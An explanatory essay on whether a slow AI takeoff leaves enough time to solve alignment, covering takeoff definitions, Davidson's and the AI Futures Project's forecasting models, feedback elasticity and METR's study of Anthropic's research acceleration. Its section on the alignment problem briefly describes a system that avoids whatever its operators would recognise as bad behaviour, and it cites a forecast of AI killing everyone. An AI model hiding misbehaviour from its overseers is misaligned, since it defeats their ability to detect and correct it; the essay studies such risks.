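# Whether a slow AI takeoff leaves enough time to solve the alignment problem

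## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing much of the work of AI research to being far better than the best humans at almost everything. The alignment problem is the problem of making highly capable AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. People who expect a slow takeoff often find it reassuring because they think developers will have powerful systems to study, and time to correct their mistakes, before any system can do irreparable harm. Whether they are right depends on how much time developers will have and how much they will need to solve the alignment problem, both of which are unknown.

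Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on alignment, divided the question in two in an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how slow a slow takeoff is and how long it takes to solve the alignment problem. He said that we don't know, but that a takeoff lasting a hundred years would be slow enough. Ten years might be enough, provided that alignment happens to have a simple solution with almost no drawbacks, that the solution scales, and that somebody finds it immediately. Byrnes thought it much more likely that people would have to work on the problem in advance.

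Ten years is a long time in software, so why might it be too short? Byrnes's reason is that having a system to study is different from knowing how to repair it. A programmer can have a program in front of her, watch it do the wrong thing as often as she likes, and still not know how to fix it. Alignment could be like that. Byrnes offered this as a possibility and did not try to show that alignment really is a problem of this kind. But the possibility is enough to block the step from "the takeoff will be slow" to "we will solve alignment along the way". That step needs a further premise about how quickly observation leads to a repair. (He also thought that a working solution might take years or decades to reach every developer who matters, and that the choice between rival approaches to building AI has to come early.)

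There is also a good argument for optimism, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord made in a piece for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Safety researchers who work long before advanced AI arrives do not know what form it will take, so some of their work may be useless. During a slow takeoff they would know much better, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread through society, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and the resulting effort might be hundreds of times greater than all the work done before. These multipliers are guesses, and they measure the quantity of work, whereas Byrnes asked about time. A hundred times as many researchers will not finish a hundred times sooner unless the work can be divided perfectly among them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord granted that work done in sequence has some advantages over work done in parallel,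 but they expected the greater quantity of work to outweigh them.

### Takeoff and timeline

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of the date when AI will reach some stated level, while a takeoff is a process that lasts for some length of time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, makes the same distinction, using "timelines" for when transformative AI arrives and "takeoff speed" for what happens afterwards.

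Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently, at least in principle. A forecaster who expects AI to match human researchers in 2030 and to take another twenty years to far surpass them has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. One who expects the first event in 2070 and the second a month later has a long timeline and a fast takeoff. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, Sam Altman laid out the four combinations as a two-by-two matrix and wrote that many people at OpenAI, the company he runs, considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. So the claim that advanced AI is decades away is not evidence of a slow takeoff, although people often make the two claims together in casual argument.

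The date and length of a takeoff may well be connected. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known proponent of the slow view, holds that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems already matter a good deal before the strongest ones exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, objected in a published exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that this claim treats the arrival date of superintelligence as fixed. In his drawing of the two curves, the slow one begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak later. The disagreement affects how much time there is in total. If Christiano is right, some of the extra time within a slow takeoff replaces quiet years before it, whereas if Yudkowsky's drawing is right, a good part of it adds to the total.

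Any estimate of a takeoff's length also depends on which events mark its start and end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date in a survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. (Language models did the main drafting of this RAND report, and human researchers checked it.) Two people who agreed on these dates and on when the takeoff began would still differ by 69 years on its length if one ended it at the first event and the other at the second.

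### Two meanings of "slow"

The older definition of takeoff speed uses clock time. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one, because he expected the effort going into AI to grow sharply once machines reached the human level, while further improvement would probably not get much harder.

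Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" proposed an economic test instead, which Kokotajlo lists alongside Bostrom's classes in a note for the research group AI Impacts. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with around 3 percent today. So in Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy grows several times faster than it does now for years before growth reaches 100 percent in a single year.

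These definitions can give different results for the same takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how with a simple model. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. If we assume that AI output triples every year and hold human output at 100 for now, the sums are as follows.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
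|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5, when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, world output rises from 101 to 200, just under a doubling. Ordinary growth of a few percent a year in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

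If the takeoff begins in year 2, when AI produces about a ninth as much as people do, and ends in year 5, when it produces three times as much, it lasts three years. Bostrom would call that moderate, since his slow takeoff lasts decades. It would not feel slow to people living through it either, because the world economy would be only a tenth larger in year 2 than at the start, then nearly quadruple over the next three years.

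If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. The first one-year doubling of the world economy begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has grown only about 12 percent in the four years before that, apart from ordinary growth, so no four-year doubling comes first. Measured between the same two points as before, the takeoff lasts about seventeen months, which Bostrom would again call moderate. His moderate category therefore includes both slow and fast takeoffs by Christiano's test. In this model, the boundary between the two is close to a tripling of AI output per year.

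The definitions can also conflict in the other direction. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expects no four-year doubling before the end, partly for a reason that has little to do with how fast AI improves. He thinks regulation and institutional reluctance keep new technology out of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so he sees little gain from an AI that does it in an hour, because the remaining delay is bureaucratic. His main forecast is that growth stays near 5 percent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore all such barriers kills everyone. Yudkowsky also expects the takeoff itself to be short. But the same barriers could hold back the economic effects of a takeoff that lasted twenty years, which would then fail Christiano's test while being at least close to slow in Bostrom's sense.

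Christiano's test has some historical support as a description of how economies normally behave. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A takeoff that failed the test would therefore be the first such case in about five thousand years. But the early figures are sparse, and Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligent AI would not be constrained by the economy's usual pattern of growth.

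Writers also use "slow" in a third sense, to mean that progress is continuous, without sudden jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. People had called such forecasts "slow", but Davidson thinks that label is wrong. The piece compares this kind of takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff that lasts years as slow, so the three-year takeoff is slow by their definition because of its length alone.

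Calendar time matters most for the alignment question, because research takes months and years no matter how many times the economy doubles in that period. The economic test indicates whether governments and the public will have seen AI transform ordinary life before the most dangerous systems exist. A three-year takeoff that passes the test gives plenty of warning but leaves only three years for alignment research.

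### The alignment problem and the time it needs

Developers train a modern AI system, a large neural network, on examples and on scores for its outputs, then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The alignment problem arises because a system can do well in training and testing and still pursue something its developers didn't intend once it is more capable or faces a new situation. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of a system that avoids whatever its operators would recognise as bad behaviour, and so may look to them like a success. Misalignment differs from incompetence, since a misaligned system may be very good at what it does. It also differs from misuse, since a system that faithfully helps a criminal developer is aligned with that developer even though it is dangerous.

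An alignment solution protects people only once it is in use, so from here on "the time needed" means the time until a working solution exists, developers have built it into the leading systems, and every developer who matters uses it. How long that last step takes depends on what Byrnes and others call the alignment tax, which is the time, money or performance that developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an equally capable unaligned one. Byrnes thought every developer might accept a safety measure that adds 1 percent to training time, but he thought the prospects much less promising if safety requires a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing before release.

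### The comparison as an inequality

With these terms the question becomes a comparison of lengths, all counted from the same date:

**time needed ≤ head start + usable window**

The head start is the time people spend on alignment before the takeoff begins. The usable window is the part of the takeoff in which alignment work can still change the outcome. It ends at the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point may come well before the takeoff is over.

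A slow takeoff does not by itself settle whether there is enough time to solve alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs twelve years of work from today and that a ten-year takeoff starts in four years. The takeoff would end fourteen years from now, but if the point of no return comes six years into it, only ten years are available and the work finishes two years late. If the same takeoff started in seven years instead, there would be thirteen years before the point of no return, which is enough.

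The time needed in this inequality depends on when the work takes place. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* attempts to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, though its two writers were not fully convinced by it. The argument rests in part on the claim that a month during the takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and perhaps use each generation of AI to help align the next. If so, it could make sense to accept less time before the takeoff in return for a longer takeoff. OpenAI's version of this trade depends on computing power. Developers who use chips as they become available leave no idle stock (a "compute overhang") that could later feed a sudden jump in capability.

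One reader replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company can certainly make the takeoff start earlier, but it is much less certain that doing so would make it last longer. If it doesn't, the company has only reduced the time available before the takeoff.

Each term in the inequality is in dispute. The usable window can be no longer than the takeoff, and forecasters disagree widely about how long the takeoff will be. The window also depends on when the takeoff begins and how early the point of no return comes. The time needed depends on how hard alignment is and on its serial time, the time taken by steps that must be done in order, which extra researchers cannot shorten. The total time needed will be shorter if early systems show the faults that later ones will have, and shorter still if AI can do much of the alignment research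 before the window closes. Developers may also be able to stretch the window by pacing, which means deliberately slowing or pausing capability research. How far they can do so depends on their lead, the number of months the front-runner can lose before a rival catches up. Any part of the head start that passes without alignment research is lost before anyone knows how long the takeoff will be.

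## How the length of a takeoff is estimated

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters estimate its length by modelling how AI research works. They need to know how much AI must improve between the start and end of the takeoff, and how quickly it will improve. The speed is harder to estimate because AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI during a takeoff.

### Davidson's model

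Tom Davidson's three-year forecast came from a model he published in 2023. Newer models have largely replaced it, but its arithmetic is still the easiest introduction to the subject. Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. A company can raise its effective compute tenfold (one order of magnitude) by training on ten times as many chips, or by finding algorithms that need a tenth of the computation for the same result.

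His takeoff runs from AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Between the two lies a gap in effective compute, so

**length of takeoff = gap ÷ speed of crossing it**

In Davidson's middle case, the gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold, and effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, or about twentyfold. The takeoff lasts 3.5 ÷ 1.3 = 2.7 years, which he rounds to three. If the gap is 1 order of magnitude and growth is 2 orders a year, the takeoff lasts six months. If the gap is 8 orders and growth is half an order a year, it lasts sixteen years. The longest takeoff is 32 times as long as the shortest because its gap is eight times as large and its growth is a quarter as fast.

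Davidson gave two reasons why AI might need only about ten times more training computation to go from doing a fifth of human tasks to doing all of them. The first is that chimpanzees perhaps could not do a fifth of human tasks however hard anyone trained them, yet human brains have only about three times as many synapses. Training a neural network three times larger in the standard way takes about ten times the computation. The second is that the tasks within a job depend on one another, and firms usually need decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of it. If they have only a few years, an AI that can take over a fifth of the work in practice may already be close to doing all of it.

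The case for a large gap is that AI has different strengths from people. People have perhaps automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that their ancestors did in 1700, when most worked on farms, but the methods they used didn't bring them close to automating the rest. AI may likewise do its first fifth of today's tasks through memory, speed and vast training data, then struggle with tasks where those advantages don't help. The comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale, as Davidson himself noted, so it doesn't rebut this argument.

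There is better evidence about the speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that training algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective compute twelve- to fifteenfold a year, or by 1.1 to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Davidson's middle case therefore needs growth only slightly faster than the historical rate. He expected the extra speed to come from AI itself. By the time AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thought it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8, and by more as it took over further tasks. In his simulations, this speedup shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

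Davidson gave a 25 percent probability that the takeoff would last under a year, 50 percent under three years and 80 percent under ten, assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100. When he instead counted from AI that could do 20 percent of AI research to AI that could do all of it, the probabilities fell to 10, 30 and 70 percent. This takeoff is longer because AI will probably be useful in AI research before it is useful in most other work, so the count begins earlier. Davidson expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower.

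### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published a more detailed model in December 2025 that follows a leading AI company through a series of milestones. The takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over a staff of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The takeoff ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A later milestone, superintelligence, is AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

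The simulated company divides its computing power between training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. As its AI improves, it can automate more of its coding and so set up experiments faster. But a hundred times as much coding labour speeds up the coding only about tenfold, because many programmers duplicate effort and wait for one another. Once AI does all the coding, the company has far more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on, so additional coders make little difference.

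From then on, the speed depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Better taste produces more progress from the same chips. The forecasters assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. In their model, the AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and the company replaces human researchers as the AI overtakes them. There is evidence that the taste of existing AI models is improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic found that in April 2026 its model Mythos Preview beat human researchers at making research decisions 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models it released in 2025.

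Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company gets through experiments. This effort makes the algorithms more efficient, though each improvement takes more effort than the one before. More efficient algorithms raise effective compute, which gives the company an AI with better taste and better coding, and the cycle repeats. The August 2026 version also includes the time needed to train a new model before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

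The takeoff's start date is calculated separately. Lifland and colleagues originally extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The start date also affects the length of the takeoff. When one reader of the December model changed a setting for how hard it is to extend the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four, probably because the takeoff began later, when chip supplies were growing more slowly. Kokotajlo was not convinced that late takeoffs would be slower. He suggested that so many chips might have accumulated by then that the takeoff would be extremely fast.

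According to provisional, second-hand figures, forecasters' median estimates of the time from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI range from 9 to 18 months, and their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If these figures are right, someone who expects a takeoff of about a year also sees a one-in-ten chance that it will take several times as long. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses 18 months, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as an input to a risk model.

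Lifland's own figures from December 2025 end at superintelligence, so they cover a longer period. With his settings, 26 percent of the simulations went from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three years. He then raised these probabilities to 30 and 60 percent to account for what the model leaves out, mainly that AI might automate the design and manufacture of chips as well as software research. That left a 40 percent chance that this period would last three years or more.

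In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusted for hardware by limiting the length of takeoff directly. He gave each simulated takeoff a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months, in case AI research has delays that the model omits. These are reasonable guesses, but the longest and shortest takeoffs in his forecast therefore come partly from his judgment rather than from calculation.

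In November 2026 the group moved its dates forward sharply, after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. The blogger thezvi replied with partial scepticism in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the probability for 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below.

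The update of 10 November 2026 mainly changes the timeline. It includes no estimate of how long AI will take to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the end of the takeoff, but it does affect the earlier part of the takeoff. If the Automated Coder had not arrived by that date and the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the company gets from one to the other in less than fourteen months.

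### Why a small difference in feedback matters

Whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, measure this with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If a company's algorithms become 1 percent more efficient while its chips and human staff stay fixed, its human and AI researchers may then add to that efficiency faster or slower than before. The percentage change in the amount they add each month is the total strength of the feedback, *E*.

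If *E* is 1, doubling efficiency also doubles the amount that researchers add each month, so efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage. If *E* is below 1, the monthly additions may still grow, but more slowly than efficiency itself, so the growth rate falls. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises even without more chips or people, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration.

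If *A* is efficiency, its growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*E*−1), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*E*) times as long as the one before. The times below assume that the first doubling takes six months and *E* stays constant.

| Feedback strength *E* | Second doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 37 years | about 1,200 years |
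| 0.9 | 6.4 months | 7.0 years | 21 years |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 5.6 months | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Someone who watched only the first two doublings could hardly distinguish an *E* of 0.9 from an *E* of 1.1. The second doubling takes 6.4 months at 0.9 and 5.6 months at 1.1, a difference that ordinary variation between model releases would hide. But the twentieth doubling comes fifteen years later at 0.9 than at 1.1. When *E* is 1.5, the second ten doublings take less than a month in total. Mathematically, any value above 1 leads to infinitely many doublings in a finite time. No real system could do this, so the feedback must weaken at some point, and how far AI advances before then depends on when that happens.

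The AI Futures model has a similar condition for the stage when AI does all the research and only its taste improves. With the median settings of December 2025, doubling effective compute raises the AI's taste by 0.248 doublings but makes the next improvement harder by 0.315 doublings. Difficulty grows faster than taste, so progress slows. This corresponds to an *E* of about 0.93 on the table's scale, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. If taste improved only about a quarter faster, the two effects would cancel out, and with any faster improvement progress would accelerate.

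In the forecasters' earlier model, built for the *AI 2027* scenario and published in April 2025, each doubling of research speed took about 70 percent as long as the one before. Eight months later their median estimate was 120 percent, meaning that each doubling would take longer than the last. Most of the difference came from a new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, based on how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. The forecasters remained very uncertain. In 38 percent of the new simulations the doublings still got faster, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as much as in the old model.

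### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the threshold AI research is currently on. In their basic model, better algorithms affect later progress by changing how hard the next discovery is and by making the AI more able to help find it. The effect on difficulty is too small to reach the threshold alone, so the AI's help has to make up the difference. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity of the effect on difficulty is well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

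Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a company whose training compute stays the same needs algorithms about 15 percent more efficient to gain one point. They also estimate that in the long run efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. So a one-point gain is enough to produce the next one only if it raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

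The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up software engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold speed-up. That is about 9 percent per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Total research output also rises by less than engineers' speed does, because research needs chips as well.

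This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the loop was not sustaining itself over those months. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. The threshold is uncertain too. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. But research effort may be growing faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. If a large rise in effort is producing only the usual growth in efficiency, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is above 15 percent.

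Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less direct way to measure the effect of better AI on research. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number for how much improving those researchers is worth compared with adding more of them. Older studies put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for one index point to be worth 15 percent. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company has published the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, this method implies a much weaker feedback loop than the engineers' reports do.

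A loop that fails the test can still produce a short takeoff, because the test holds chips and staff fixed while companies keep adding both. If AI kept advancing at its historical speed of 1.1 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, it would cross Davidson's middle gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude in about three years. Many simulations in the AI Futures model also reach superintelligence within a few years, even though taste alone would not sustain the acceleration. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops can push the total above the threshold when the software loop alone falls short, though they expect the economic loops to work more slowly.

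### The case for a longer takeoff

People who expect a long takeoff usually point to something that AI researchers would need and could not quickly get more of, most obviously chips. Past progress has relied partly on training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, which cannot continue for long if companies run short of power or money. If training compute stopped growing and AI gave no extra help, effective compute would grow only as fast as algorithms improved, about threefold (half an order of magnitude) a year. Davidson's sixteen-year case assumes this speed and a gap of eight orders of magnitude. Crossing his middle gap at the same speed would take seven years.

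A shortage of chips could also make better algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress has helped mainly in very large training runs. In their extreme example, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect. Even a large number of AI researchers would then have to wait for more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected ever larger training runs. If chips had been scarce, they might have looked for algorithms that made better use of a fixed supply.

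Experiments create a similar shortage of chips earlier in the process. By one estimate, nine-tenths of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest went into final training runs. If a company multiplies its researchers by a thousand without getting more chips, each researcher has a thousandth of the chips to experiment with. Progress then depends on whether good judgment can replace experiments. Lifland thinks a company with a vast supply of AI labour would turn to kinds of research that need fewer chips. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much progress such research would yield.

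Data may also run short. One view is that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is better training data, in which case the supply of data would limit everything else. Companies can benefit from filtering existing text only once. They have more room to create new training tasks, and AI may be able to do much of this work. Lifland thought that including data in his model would probably delay the Automated Coder a little, but he did not list it among his main reasons for changing the estimated length of the takeoff.

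AI might also improve quickly at only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by half, then progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, because AI is better at problems where it can check an answer easily, such as making code run faster, than at problems like designing a new architecture. They also consider a rapid acceleration more likely in the near term in the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms than in the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. This is a strong argument for a long takeoff in the sense used here, because top-expert-dominating AI must excel at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that was superhuman at optimising software and mediocre at everything else would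 have started the takeoff without finishing it. Such an AI might, however, discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would quickly improve its other abilities too.

The supply of chips and electricity grows slowly because factories and power stations take years to build. Local residents can also stop data centres altogether. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least twenty American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. AI could eventually speed up construction too, which mostly affects the longest forecasts. A takeoff of a few months would be over before new factories opened. During a takeoff on course to last ten years, AI would have time to improve chip design and manufacturing, which would help shorten it. Halstead thinks this makes takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. His argument would not apply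 if governments or voters blocked the new factories.

Top-expert-dominating AI doesn't require robots. If the takeoff is instead defined to end at the full automation of labour, the estimate must also include the time it takes to build machines that can do all manual work, which could be long even if the software is ready.

### Why the length remains unknown

AI companies could measure many of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would ask for, including spending on experiments and on running AI researchers, the compute that went into models trained since 2024, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They found no data on spending on AI researchers, and almost no usable evidence for how much one more point of AI capability adds to research effort, the number they compared with the 15 percent threshold. Studies of AI assistance usually measure how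 much faster people finish particular tasks. A company could instead give some teams a better model than others and compare their progress over several months, but nobody has published such a trial.

Past data are of limited help because AI companies increased staff and chips at the same time. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year in the early 2020s, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This makes it hard to tell which of the two was limiting progress, and so hard to predict what would happen if AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as many researchers. One study tried to find out by using changes in the price of chips relative to labour, but its results were inconclusive. In the AI Futures model, the 90 percent range for the possible speed-up from unlimited coding labour is twofold to about two hundredfold.

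Even a precise measurement of past returns to research might not apply during a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. This is valid while efficiency grows at a steady rate, as it did when people were doing nearly all the research. During a takeoff, the rate would no longer be steady, so the calculation would no longer be justified.

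The value of research taste far beyond the human range is even harder to know. In the AI Futures model, every three standard deviations of taste multiply the value of each experiment by 3.7. If that rule held beyond the human range, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about fifty times as much from each experiment. No human researcher has been that good. Even a perfect choice of experiments may be worth only ten times an average one, in which case the feedback would weaken much sooner than the rule implies. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on the speed of takeoff than on its date, and that disputes about how to model a takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about any of the parameters.

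## When a takeoff begins and when the usable time ends

The AI Futures Project dates the start of takeoff from the Automated Coder, and Davidson dated it from when AI could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks. An AI company would approach either milestone gradually and mostly in private, so people outside it would have to infer from other signs that a takeoff had begun. The end of the usable time may be even harder to see, because nothing dramatic has to happen when it becomes too late to change the outcome.

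### Signs that a takeoff has begun

One sign of a takeoff is the amount of code an AI company produces. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this implied about a single researcher's output. If a line of the new code is as good as an old one and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled that output under every economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since an AI can write a long program as easily as a short one. Even a researcher who works twice as fast may have to wait for chips to run the next experiment.

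In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for the model Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The company's gain can be much smaller. If AI makes 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only about twice as fast.

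What AI can do by itself is closer to the definition of a takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue. On this account, AI was already doing a good deal of AI research under human direction, which may or may not count as "much of the work".

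The pace of progress matters most for the alignment question because it determines how quickly time runs out. That pace can change long before full automation. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. A company that waited for full automation before declaring a takeoff could miss most of the takeoff.

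### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace directly in the study that led the AI Futures Project to move its dates forward. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

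*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes long passages from METR's account of what it saw ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Anthropic showed METR's researchers test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. The researchers also read internal surveys and held about fifteen interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

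The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this result with its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team.

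METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80 percent is a share of the added speed. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times if the pace has risen to 1.3, and about 2.1 times if it has risen to 3.

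Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that these would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full.

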